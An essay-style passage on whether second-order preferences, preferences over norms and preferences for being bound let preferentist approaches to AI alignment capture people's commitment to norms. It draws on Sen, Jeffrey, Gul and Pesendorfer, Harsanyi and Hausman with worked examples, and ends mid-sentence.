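# Second-order preferences and preferences over norms as a defence of preferentism

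## What is the reply, and which criticism does it answer?

Preferentism is a family of views that treat preferences as the basis of value, rational choice or AI alignment. Preferentists about welfare hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Economists use preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare when they judge policies and markets, as Li (2026) recounts in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Rational choice theorists describe a rational agent as one who acts to satisfy her preferences as far as she can. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, has adopted both ideas. Preferentists in this field identify values with people's preferences and try to build systems that learn and satisfy them.

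Critics of preferentism argue that preferences leave out people's commitment to norms. People keep secrets they would love to tell and pay debts that nobody would collect, and the critics doubt that a ranking of what someone wants can capture this. The economist Amartya Sen calls it commitment, which means acting on a principle or obligation even against one's own welfare or goals. One reply is that people want more than outcomes. They also want certain rules to hold and some of those rules to restrain them, and they want to act on some of their desires and not on others. If all of these are preferences, a full account of a person's preferences includes her commitments.

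### Preferences, utility functions and norms

A preference ranks one option or state of affairs above another. The word covers at least three attitudes, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes: a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for one over the other, and an overall judgement that one is better. These can conflict. A smoker may choose a cigarette, get little pleasure from it and judge that she would be better off without it.

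A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. She can rank any two options or call them equal (completeness). If she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C (transitivity). Her ranking of gambles varies continuously with their odds (continuity). Mixing a third prospect into two gambles, with the same probability in each, does not change how she ranks them (independence). Someone whose preferences meet these conditions acts as though she were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numbers. The function represents her ranking but not her reasons for it.

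Preference learning works backwards to such a function. Researchers take people's choices, comparisons or statements and infer a utility function from them, or a reward function, which scores each step of an activity, usually in order to train an AI system. Since people make mistakes, the most common model assumes only that they pick better options more often:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of expected utility, she picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, about 73% when β is 1, and about 95% when β is 3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most prominent method of this kind, human annotators compare outputs of a language model, a second model learns to predict their verdicts,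 and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

A norm is a rule about what people in some group or role must, may or must not do. For example, drivers must keep to one side of the road, and judges must not hear cases about their relatives. A norm is in force when a group accepts it, expects its members to comply, and enforces it. A norm can be in force without any justification, like a custom that bars one caste from the village well.

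### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and Carroll wrote their paper with Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. The four borrowed the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and defined the preferentist approach to AI alignment by four theses:

1. Rational choice theory describes people. Approximate maximisation of preference satisfaction is a good model of human behaviour, and a utility or reward function can represent the preferences.
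2. Expected utility theory is the standard of rationality. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems accordingly.
3. Alignment with one person is preference matching. An aligned system acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. Alignment with many people is preference aggregation. An aligned system acts so as to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

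Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a cluster of views and add that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four. Much of their criticism is about topics other than norms, such as the limits of human reasoning or values that are hard to compare on a single scale. The part about norms starts from the claim that people construct their preferences out of reasons, values and norms.

The critics model the construction of a preference in three stages. Someone with two job offers, for example, first evaluates each on several criteria, such as pay, usefulness to others and time with her family. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, as far as she can, and ranks the offers. Finally, she decides. Her preference is the ranking from the second stage. The critics call preference a "thin" concept because it records that A is better than B but not what makes A better. A learner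 who knows only the ranking will have trouble placing a third offer, because it does not show which features of the first two mattered to her.

A person may follow a norm because it is convenient, in which case it affects her preferences like any other fact about her surroundings, or the norm may be part of what she cares about. Expected utility theory treats the two cases alike, since it takes preferences as given and requires only that they be coherent. The critics point out that it offers no guidance on which preferences a person ought to have, for example on whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

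Their second observation is that RLHF annotators mostly do not report what they would like for themselves. Developers ask them how well an output follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, and the annotators apply that standard. The judgements used in training as "preferences" therefore derive from a norm for the task, and a machine can use them to approximate that norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are proxies for values and should not themselves be the target of alignment. They propose instead aligning each system with normative standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

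### The premises of the reply

A preferentist can accept a good deal of this and still deny that anything has gone missing. Her argument runs as follows:

1. People prefer that certain norms be in force in the groups they belong to or care about. These are preferences over norms.
2. People prefer that some rules restrict their own later choices (a preference for being bound), and they prefer having or acting on some of their preferences rather than others (second-order preferences).
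3. All of these attitudes are preferences.
4. A person's commitment to a norm consists in preferences of these kinds.
5. Therefore a complete model of a person's preferences contains her commitment to norms.

"Complete" in the conclusion means that the model leaves no preference out. The reply does not depend on the separate completeness condition on utility functions, which is the ability to rank every pair of options.

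The critics themselves give an example of premise 1 when they list a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality among the preferences that social life shapes. Premise 2 is true of anyone who hands a friend the car keys before the first drink. Premise 3 is almost true by definition, because the idea of a comparative attitude doesn't limit what can be compared. The thinness that the critics complain about helps the preferentist here, because a concept that carries no information about reasons can cover attitudes to rules as easily as attitudes to fruit.

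The reply works only if premise 3 is about preferences in the sense of overall judgements. Few people ever get to choose between a society that keeps promises and one that does not, so their choices reveal little about which norms they prefer. Most of the data that recommender systems learn from are choices, so those data have the same limitation. What people like is no better a guide, since someone can think a rule is right and still find it tiresome.

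Premise 4 often goes unstated, but the argument is invalid without it. A critic could grant that people have all the preferences in premises 1 and 2 and still maintain that a model of them records people's opinions about norms, which is less than their commitment to them. The preferentist also risks winning by definition. Dale and Saad remark in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that proposals to align AI with human preferences agree partly in words only, because "human preferences" is such a flexible expression. If it covers every attitude a person can take to a rule, the preferentist reaches her conclusion with little argument, and the dispute moves on to which of those preferences deserve weight.

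Even a sound version of the argument would not support all four theses. It would support the assumption behind the first, that preferences adequately represent what people value. It would also make the third more plausible, since a system that matched all of a person's preferences would have to take into account their preferences about norms. But it would not support expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. It would not help with aggregation either, because one person may prefer that a norm hold while another prefers that it lapse.

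### Recursive preferences and the critics' answer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate a similar reply, which they call "recursive preference modeling". In a recursive model, one person's utility depends on another's. For example, U_A = u_A + w · U_B, where u_A is what A has at stake herself and w is the weight she gives to B's utility. A modeller can similarly let preferences depend on social and moral norms, to reflect how people predict and respond to the rules around them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this partly solves the problem that preferences are social.

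They then give three reasons for thinking it insufficient. First, the model still risks treating preferences as the foundation, when values and norms generated them. Second, it limits a system's ability to reason about those norms, especially about whether a norm is influencing a person appropriately. Many norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. Third, when a person's social surroundings could give her any of several rankings, the model does not determine which one an AI system should serve.

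However, recursive modelling does not quite match the reply, because it represents preferences that depend on norms, whereas the reply appeals to preferences about norms. A reader who keeps quiet in a library because others would glare has a preference that depends on a norm, while a reader who votes to keep the library silent has a preference about the norm itself. The charge about foundations is therefore a limited objection, since a preferentist can agree that norms came first and still hold that a full record of the resulting preferences includes the person's attitude to those norms. The problem of choosing among rankings is more serious. Second-order preferences only add another ranking unless they have some authority over the rest, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on the will is often taken to imply they do.

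### Who holds parts of it

Two of the four critics, Ashton and Franklin, had defended parts of the reply two years earlier in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). They call second-order preferences "meta-preferences", as alignment writers do, and assert that a meta-preference "is itself a preference", which is premise 3 for one of the attitudes on the list. Their example is a person who enjoys a film and wishes that he did not. They argue that recommender systems change what users like and that some users welcome the change, so we can distinguish welcome changes from manipulation only if we know users' meta-preferences.

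In the same year, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called meta-preferences "a necessary component" of any ethical framework for preference change. They were responding to theories on which serving a person means respecting what she would want if she were fully informed, calm and had enough time. They replied that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that not everybody shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. They add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Both papers define preference by liking and disliking, which is a looser sense than the reply needs, and neither extends the discussion from preferences about preferences to preferences about norms.

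Franklin and Zhi-Xuan have since argued against this defence. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, which also lists Franklin among its core contributors, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) treat meta-preferences as one of several repairs to the preference framework that reveal the defect they were meant to fix. Each repair, they contend, has to import normative concepts from outside the framework, because a preference ranking can't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances disqualify a choice. They concede that preference models can technically represent norm-following, for example with strategies that depend on the norm, but object that such models miss what a practice like applauding a performance means to the people who share it.

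This nearly reverses the 2022 position, in which a person's own meta-preferences determined what counts as an improved preference. By 2025, something outside her preferences has to determine it. The two positions could be reconciled if meta-preferences determine what a person accepts and a further judgement determines which meta-preferences to trust, but that would give the critics most of what they want.

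A more recent paper, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), counts commitments as preferences. It divides human preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and abstract values. Commitments belong to the identity layer, which the paper connects with higher-order preferences about which motives should govern action. In its formal sketch, an AI system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the total conflict that may build up between her layers over time. Kanwal and Tran call these limits meta-preferences, and say explicitly that they restrict which policies the system may follow and are not part of the reward. So the part of the scheme that looks most like a rule is outside what the system maximises, and it constrains the system, whereas the reply is about rules that constrain the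 person.

None of these works contains the whole argument. The five steps above are a reconstruction from claims that different authors make for different purposes. The argument requires premise 4, but none of these authors defends it.

### The nurse

A nurse learns at work that her hospital is treating her brother's fiancée for addiction. Her brother does not know, and she would like to tell him. Five facts about her situation are easy to confuse with one another.

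1. She wants to tell him. This is a first-order preference, a preference about actions or outcomes.
2. She wants not to be moved by that wish. This is a second-order preference.
3. She wants confidentiality to hold in hospitals. This is a preference over norms.
4. She wants the rule to bind her too. This is a preference for being bound.
5. She is bound whatever she wants. She has an obligation that does not lapse merely because she stops wanting to comply.

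Small changes to the story show that these can occur separately. A colleague might want every hospital to protect its patients' secrets but hope for an exception in his own case, so he has the preference over norms without the preference for being bound. The nurse might want to be rid of her wish to tell only because she thinks gossip is beneath her, without considering hospital rules at all. Her brother may well favour confidentiality in hospitals, but he doesn't work in one, so he has no duty to the patients under the staff's rule. Norms of this kind apply to people in particular roles. Li makes this point about AI in healthcare, where nurses may prioritise holistic care and patient advocacy while physicians prioritise diagnosis and treatment, though both work under shared principles such as respect for autonomy. A pooled ranking of the two groups' preferences could obscure those differences.

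Suppose that after a bad month the nurse stops caring. She no longer minds her wish to tell, has no view about how hospitals should run, and would be glad if the rule did not apply to her. An accurate model of her preferences would drop the second, third and fourth entries. On the ordinary view of professional duty, the fifth fact still holds, and a preferentist must either explain it in terms of preferences or deny it.

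The collapse objection is that the reply erases the difference between valuing a norm and being bound by it. The model could include everything the nurse wants and still leave out the fact that she owes the patient her silence, even when she has no desire to keep it.

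## How do preferences about preferences differ from preferences about norms?

The nurse's attitudes all count as preferences, but they rank different kinds of things. Her wish not to be moved by temptation ranks her own preferences, her wish for confidentiality ranks ways hospitals might run, and her wish to be bound ranks the sets of options she might face later. A preferentist who wants to include them all in one model has to decide how to represent each one. Philosophers and economists have developed formal statements that fit, mostly for other purposes.

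### Preferring a preference

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the first formal illustration of a second-order preference in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), according to Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*. Jeffrey's case is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining and would rather have the opposite preference. If S stands for "I smoke", A for "I abstain" and Pref for the relation of preferring, we can write his condition in two lines:

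S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

The upper line means that he prefers smoking to abstaining. The lower line means that he would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking. He would contradict himself if he held both S Pref A and A Pref S, but the two lines are consistent because the lower one only ranks having one of those preferences above having the other.

Jeffrey could write this because people rank propositions in his decision theory. The desirability of a proposition is the utility a person expects if it is true, des(X) = E(u | X). She prefers X to Y when des(X) is greater than des(Y). "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition about the smoker, so it has a desirability like any other.

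Suppose a smoker values smoking with a craving at 3, abstaining with a craving at 2, and abstaining without one at 8. He is almost certain that he has the craving, so smoking has a desirability of about 3 and abstaining about 2. But if he preferred abstaining, the craving would be gone, so preferring to abstain has a desirability of 8, against about 3 for preferring to smoke. He therefore prefers smoking to abstaining, but would rather prefer abstaining.

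If the smoker's preference for smoking did nothing except make him smoke, it would be exactly as desirable to him as smoking, and he would prefer to keep it. A second-order preference can therefore conflict with a first-order one only if the first-order preference matters for some reason beyond the next choice it settles. The smoker's craving might make abstinence miserable or lead to years of cigarettes, or he might simply dislike being the sort of person who has it.

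In 1980, the philosopher Sören Halldén proposed a measure of how much a preference is worth, as Ji recounts. For example, a patient faces brain surgery that will leave her unable to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice, and the surgeon asks which ability she wants to keep. Under Halldén's measure, the value of each preference is the difference in utility between the two drinks. If orange juice has a utility of 9 for her, grape juice 8, water 6 and petrol 0, then preferring water to petrol is worth 6, and preferring orange juice to grape juice is worth 1. However, the measure gives a value only to preferences that the person already has and approves of, so it cannot represent Jeffrey's smoker.

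Ji's own model lets the approved ranking differ from the actual one. To prefer a preference, in this model, is to prefer behaving as if one held it. That is narrower than a wish about one's state of mind: a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish to be rid of the urge, and Ji calls that wish a second-order desire. The model gives a value to the act of choosing option x from a menu A, a set of available options:

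V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good an option is on the ranking the person thinks she should ideally have, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges her choice. Suppose her ideal ranking gives coffee 5 and beer 2, and both are on the menu. If she judges herself against the best option, choosing coffee scores 0 and choosing beer scores −3, so she can feel guilt but not pride. If she judges herself against the worst option, coffee scores 3 and beer 0. When coffee is the only drink, it scores 0 on either standard, because she gave up nothing for it.

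As long as the menu stays the same, r(A) is constant, so the formula ranks drinks exactly as v does. Ji concludes that nobody can distinguish a second-order preference from a first-order one by watching choices from a single menu; the difference appears only when the menu changes.

### Ranking whole orderings

Jeffrey's smoker compares two attitudes to one pair of options, whereas Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, compared complete orderings. He used the prisoner's dilemma to show why someone might want to compare them. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

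Suppose two fishing crews agree to limit their catch and cannot observe each other. Each can keep to the limit or exceed it. The table ranks the four outcomes for one crew, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under three preference orderings.

| This crew, other crew | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps, keeps | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeps, exceeds | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exceeds, keeps | 4 | 3 | 2 |
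| Exceeds, exceeds | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both crews actually have the prisoner's dilemma ordering. Exceeding the limit is better for each crew whether the other keeps to it (4 against 3) or exceeds it (2 against 1). Both therefore exceed it and get their third-best outcome (2).

If both crews act as if they had the other-regarding ordering, keeping to the limit is better whatever the other does (4 against 2, or 3 against 1), so both keep to it. Their actual preferences have not changed, and by those preferences each crew now gets an outcome ranked 3, instead of the 2 it got when both acted on them.

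The assurance ordering leads to the same result less reliably. A crew that acts on it keeps to the limit if it expects the other to do so (4 against 3) and exceeds it otherwise (2 against 1). If we treat the ranks as utilities, the crew keeps to the limit only when it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A crew that acts on the other-regarding ordering keeps to the limit whatever it expects, but if it is the only crew to act on that ordering, it gets its worst outcome and its rival gets the best one.

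Sen then ranked the orderings themselves by a moral standard, with the other-regarding ordering at the top and the prisoner's dilemma ordering at the bottom:

Other-regarding ≻ₘ Assurance ≻ₘ Prisoner's dilemma

The subscript marks a moral ranking of preference orderings, which Sen calls a meta-ranking. Four outcomes allow 24 orderings without ties, but a meta-ranking can be useful without ranking them all. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen proposed meta-rankings as a general way to express moral judgements. The essay, which the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes at length, mocks the economic agent who has a single "all-purpose preference ordering" for his welfare, his choices and his moral views.

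Ji objects that the 1977 proposal technically describes a first-order preference over numbers, where higher numbers stand for more moral outcomes. This description doesn't fit the game above, because the crews' moral ranking compares orderings of the four outcomes and doesn't give any outcome a moral score.

For the preferentist, the more important difference is between judging a preference morally best and wanting to have it. A moral meta-ranking is a judgement about preferences, and a person can make it without wanting to live up to it. A skipper might agree that the other-regarding ordering is morally best and be glad that he does not have it. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, quotes a later description by Sen, in which meta-rankings reflect what a person would like his preference to be. Meta-rankings in that sense are second-order preferences. A model of the skipper's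 preferences could omit a purely moral meta-ranking and still be complete, because such a ranking is not a preference.

### Preferring a norm

Suppose the crews stop relying on goodwill, and one of them campaigns for the harbour to adopt a catch limit with inspections. Write s(N) for the state of the harbour in which the limit is a norm in force, and s(0) for its state without one. The crew's attitude is:

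s(N) ≻ s(0)

Both sides of this expression are states of a society, not preferences of the crew's own. The campaigning crew's preference is therefore first-order in form, like a preference for a deeper harbour, although its subject is normative. The smoker's preference differs in form because its objects are other preferences of his.

People also need to specify which state of affairs they have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody prefers coffee as such to tea as such, and that people instead prefer, for example, drinking one to drinking the other. In the same way, "I prefer the catch limit" could express three different preferences. I might prefer that the harbour accept and enforce the limit, that everyone obey it, or that I obey it myself.

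John Harsanyi, an economist, distinguished two preference orderings in a 1955 article on welfare and ethics. A person's subjective preferences rank social situations by everything she cares about, including her own position. Her ethical preferences rank the same situations from an impersonal standpoint, which Harsanyi modelled by supposing that she has an equal chance of being anyone in them. With n people, the ethical value of a situation s is the average of their utilities:

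W(s) = (u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)) / n

Suppose three fishing crews share a harbour and we can compare their utilities. Without a catch limit, the crew with the biggest boat gets 8 and the other two get 2 each. With a limit, that crew gets 6 and the others get 5 each. If the crew with the biggest boat cares only about its own catch, its subjective preference is against the limit, which lowers its utility from 8 to 6. Its ethical preference is for the limit, which raises the average from 4 to about 5.3. Both preferences are first-order because they rank the same two states of the harbour.

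Ethical preferences and preferences over norms overlap but are not the same. The big boat's crew might want a licensing rule only because it keeps newcomers out, which is a preference over norms but not an ethical one. The crew might also have an ethical preference about the weather, which involves no norm.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* reports Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's scheme offers no way of choosing between the ethical and subjective orderings when they conflict. One remedy is a meta-ranking, which could place the ethical ordering above the subjective one. But a meta-ranking is a preference about one's own preferences, and the crew may have a preference about the harbour without having a preference of that kind.

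Silva-Leander's formal account shows how easily preferences about preferences can be conflated with preferences about norms. It gives each person two orderings, one based on self-centred motives (including sympathy) and another based on reasoned, impartial ones, and calls the second a meta-preference. But both orderings rank the same options, so the second is formally more like Harsanyi's ethical preference than Jeffrey's second-order preference. Silva-Leander also requires everyone in a group to share the meta-preference. The smoker's wish to lose his taste for tobacco would not count as one, because others need not share it.

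Whatever we call the two orderings, they make it harder to infer people's preferences from their choices. In Silva-Leander's model, an observer who sees someone choose x over y can infer that at least one ordering favoured x, but not which one. A fishing crew that stays under its catch limit, for example, might be acting on principle or might have no room for more fish.

### Preferring fewer options

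In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The story has become the standard example of a preference for being bound. Economists named a 2006 study of a savings product in the Philippines after it. Dean (2022) lists that study among the influential empirical papers on self-control in *Temptation and Self Control*.

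The usual formal treatment is by Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, who studied preferences over menus. Their example is a woman who, in the morning, prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She chooses a vegetarian restaurant so that the hamburger will not be on the menu. If a stands for sailing past the Sirens and b for steering towards them, Ulysses has the same pattern:

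{a} ≻ {a, b}

The braces mark menus, so this means that he prefers having only a to having a choice between a and b. Gul and Pesendorfer say that a person has a "preference for commitment" at a menu if she strictly prefers some smaller menu within it. By commitment they mean a restriction on later options, which need not involve commitment in Sen's sense of acting on a principle.

A standard decision-maker never has this pattern. She values a menu by its best option, so adding b to a menu that contains a cannot make her worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer replace that assumption with a weaker one, Set Betweenness: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Together with completeness and transitivity, continuity and independence (the conditions familiar from expected utility theory, now applied to menus), it is equivalent to the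 following formula:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over the options in A. The function u ranks options as the person would if she could settle the matter in advance, and v measures how strongly each option tempts her. When the time comes, she chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses.

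Let a be sailing past the Sirens and b be steering towards them, with u(a) = 10 and u(b) = 0. Sailing past has no temptation value. If the song has a temptation value of 6, the menu {a} is worth 10 and the menu {a, b} is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Ulysses would resist, but having to resist reduces the menu's value by 6, so the rope is worth 6 to him. If the song's temptation value is 20, he would steer towards the Sirens, and {a, b} would be worth 20 − 20 = 0, the same as {b}.

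A person can therefore want a restriction even though she expects to behave well without it. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) describes a laboratory test for such people. Participants did a tedious task and ranked menus that did or did not allow them to read a story during it. A random mechanism then determined which menus they got, so Toussaert could observe people who had asked for the restriction but still faced the choice.

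Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their model with an older approach that the economist Robert Strotz introduced in 1955. In Strotz's approach, a person's preferences change between the two periods, and her earlier self tries to outmanoeuvre her later self. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same and already include her dislike of being tempted. The preferentist has reason to favour their model because it makes the wish for a rope part of one consistent set of preferences. On Strotz's approach, the preferentist would have to explain why the self who ties the knots speaks for the person more than the self who struggles against them.

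### A rope and a duty

The menu model represents restraint, which takes an option away, as Ulysses' rope does. An obligation instead leaves the option available but makes it wrong to take. The nurse can still telephone her brother, but she wrongs her patient if she does. If Ulysses' knots slip and he steers for the rocks, he may be foolish and may wrong his crew, but he violates no duty created by the rope.

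We can express the difference by adding a second set to the model. Let A be the set of things a person can do, and let P(A) be the part of it that she is permitted to do. A rope that prevents her from doing b changes A from {a, b} to {a}. A rule of confidentiality leaves A as {keep, tell} and changes P(A) from {keep, tell} to {keep}. A financial penalty changes neither set and only makes b more expensive. Someone who loses a deposit for skipping the gym usually owes nothing more, but a nurse who pays a fine for telling a secret still did something she had no right to do.

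A person who prefers to be bound may therefore prefer a smaller menu, or she may prefer to face the full menu under a rule that permits only part of it. Gul and Pesendorfer's model ranks only menus, so it can represent only the preference for a smaller menu. To represent the nurse's wish to be under a duty, a preferentist needs a model that ranks menus paired with permissions.

Even this richer ranking would not represent the duty itself, which is the fact that "tell" is missing from P(A). The preferentist may still argue that somebody's preferences determine what P(A) contains, but a ranking of menus does not imply that they do.

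Menu preferences can even reveal a wish to escape a norm. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a charity collector prefers the menu {walk on} to the menu {walk on, give}. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, she has a preference for commitment. But she wants to avoid feeling obliged to give, which is the opposite of what the nurse wants.

### When only one of the attitudes is present

Jeffrey's smoker might have a second-order preference and neither of the other two kinds. He wishes he preferred abstaining, but he opposes smoking bans and would not let anyone lock up his cigarettes, because he would still have the craving and no way to relieve it. A woman in a landlocked country might want whaling nations to observe a ban on whaling. She has a preference over norms, but she has no desire to hunt whales that she could wish she lacked, and no whaling equipment to give up.

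Ulysses wants to be bound to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive. He shows no sign of wanting to be free of his longing for their song, because wax would have spared him that longing and he gave it all to his crew. He also doesn't care whether there is a rule about Sirens.

The two attitudes can also conflict. If Ji's coffee drinker judges herself against the worst option, she scores 3 for choosing coffee when beer is available and 0 when it is not. If she cares about pride in her choice, she wants beer to be available. She would then refuse the restriction that Gul and Pesendorfer's lunch customer seeks, because of her second-order preference.

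*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji 2026) opens with an example that contrasts a preference about preferences with a norm. A husband asks his wife why she did not simply tell him to do the dishes, and she replies that he should want to do them. A household rule might get the dishes done and still leave her dissatisfied. Her wish is about someone else's preferences, so it falls outside second-order preferences as defined here, but it shows that a norm can be in force without satisfying a preference about preferences.

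### What each premise requires

The reply's first premise, that people prefer certain norms to be in force, requires only preferences over norms. An ordinary utility function can represent these if the outcomes it ranks include facts about which norms are in force. If a model leaves those facts out, its description of the outcomes is incomplete, and the modeller can add them without ranking any preferences.

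The second premise is that people want to be bound and want to act on some of their preferences rather than others. Representing the desire to be bound requires a ranking of menus, or of menus with permissions. Representing the desire to have certain preferences requires a ranking of preferences or of whole orderings. A utility function over catches of fish represents neither desire, even if it accurately predicts what each crew will land.

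The third premise is that all of these attitudes are preferences. Each is a preference when taken separately, but a complete model has to compare them, so their objects must be of the same kind. Jeffrey treats the objects of preference as propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking", "the catch limit is in force" and "tomorrow I can only sail past" are all propositions, so one desirability function can rank all three.

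"I have a duty to keep this secret" is a proposition too, so the nurse's ranking can include it, but its place there does not determine whether it is true.

The fourth premise, that commitment to a norm consists in attitudes of these kinds, is the most demanding. The nurse's colleague has a preference over norms but hopes for an exemption, so he lacks commitment. A nurse who only thinks gossip is beneath her has a second-order preference but also lacks commitment, as does Ulysses, who wants to be tied to the mast. A preferentist therefore cannot identify commitment with any one of these attitudes. She has to specify a combination of them and show that someone who has it is acting on a principle and not just getting what they want.

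## Can a preference ordering represent commitment to a rule?

Sen doubted that any combination of preferences would amount to commitment. In "Rational Fools" he contrasted commitment with sympathy, in which another person's fortunes affect your own welfare. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you campaign against it for that reason, you act from sympathy. If hearing about it leaves you no worse off but you campaign because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment.

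Sen defined a committed act as one that the person expects to bring her less welfare than some other act open to her. But he allowed for cases where duty and welfare favour the same act. According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, he required only that they favour different acts in at least one situation that might have arisen. So a nurse who enjoys keeping secrets can still be committed to confidentiality, provided she would keep them if she didn't enjoy it.

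Sen wrote that commitment separates a person's choices from her welfare. A preferentist who uses "preferences" to mean overall judgements can accept this, because the nurse can judge silence better overall even though telling would be a relief. In 1977 Sen was criticising a narrower theory. *Amartya Sen's commitments* traces that theory to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who took it as a first principle that every economic agent acts only from self-interest.

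### From welfare to goals

In "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (1985), Sen moved the wedge. He separated three assumptions that economists usually made together:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: each of her choices serves her own goals, whatever those are.

Sympathy violates self-centred welfare. A donor who gives to famine relief and feels no better for it violates the self-welfare goal assumption, but she is still pursuing her own goal of feeding people. Sen claimed that commitment can also violate self-goal choice, in which case a person does not choose what best serves her own goals. The fishing crews that keep to their catch limit are an example if each would serve its goals better by exceeding the limit, whatever the other crew did.

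In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on Sen, Peacock points out that this closely resembles Sen's earlier account of players who act as if they had a different ranking. Sen refused to infer that such players had acquired a new goal. He repeated the claim in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), where he credited the economist Gary Becker with a broader idea of self-interest and argued that people can also follow rules that go beyond all their own goals, even unselfish ones.

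If Sen is right, the reply fails because its fourth premise, that commitment consists in preferences, is false. Even a complete list of the nurse's goals would not include her reason for keeping quiet.

In "Construing Sen on Commitment" (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit disputed Sen's claim and distinguished two things Sen might mean. A person might change her goals in the light of what other people want, which Pettit called goal-modifying commitment. Or she might act on other people's goals without making them her own, which he called goal-displacing commitment. Pettit had no difficulty with the first kind but found the second very hard to make sense of, because we ordinarily understand acting intentionally as pursuing a goal one has in the light of one's beliefs. If the nurse keeps quiet on purpose, she has at least the goal of keeping quiet.

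Sen answered in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a traveller in a window seat on a sunny day. Her neighbour asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game better. She likes the sun and thinks the game is a silly waste of his time, but she does so. In Sen's view, she accepts a limit on how far she may press her own goals when someone else is pursuing his, without adopting the goal of helping him to play.

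Pettit could say that the traveller has the goal of being considerate. But a goal normally gives a person reason to seek out ways of achieving it, and she has no reason to walk down the aisle looking for other shades to lower. If "goal" also covers limits of this kind, her case is consistent with Pettit's principle, but the principle no longer rules out anything Sen wanted to assert.

### Hausman's total comparative evaluations

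The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman offered preferentists a different defence, which does not depend on what counts as a goal. In "Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference" (2005) and the book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argued that economists should use "preference" to mean only a total comparative evaluation. In this sense, someone prefers x to y if they rank x above y after considering everything they think is relevant to the choice, which may include moral duties as well as tastes and interests. The nurse who keeps quiet out of duty therefore prefers keeping quiet. Her commitment does not override her preference, because it helped shape that preference.

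Hausman was choosing among senses of "preference" that economists had conflated. Besides choice and overall judgement, *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* lists a ranking by expected advantage to oneself. The choice sense leaves out attitudes that never affect behaviour, such as Hausman's example of a preference for peace over war in the twenty-third century. Sen called the expected-advantage sense usual in 1977, though Hausman thinks few economists use it. Counter-preferential choice is easy to find in this sense, because anyone who keeps a promise against their own expected advantage acts against a preference.

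Part of the disagreement between Sen and Hausman is about words. Both accept that people act on principle even when this leaves them worse off, but they disagree about whether to represent the principle as part of a person's preference ranking or separately. Hausman has a practical reason for including it in the ranking. Economists explain choices by combining preferences with beliefs, so if some motives lay outside a person's preferences, an economist who knew her preferences and beliefs would still not know what she would do. Economists can still study duty by asking why people have the preferences they have.

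Hausman's definition implies that if the nurse can rank her options at all, there is a ranking that includes her commitment, but it does not describe that ranking. Predicting her conduct requires knowing how the rule combines with everything else she cares about. Economists and philosophers have worked out several ways it might do so.

### A price on breaking the rule

The simplest construction adds a term for the norm to the utility function. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in "Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games", wrote the utility of an act a as:

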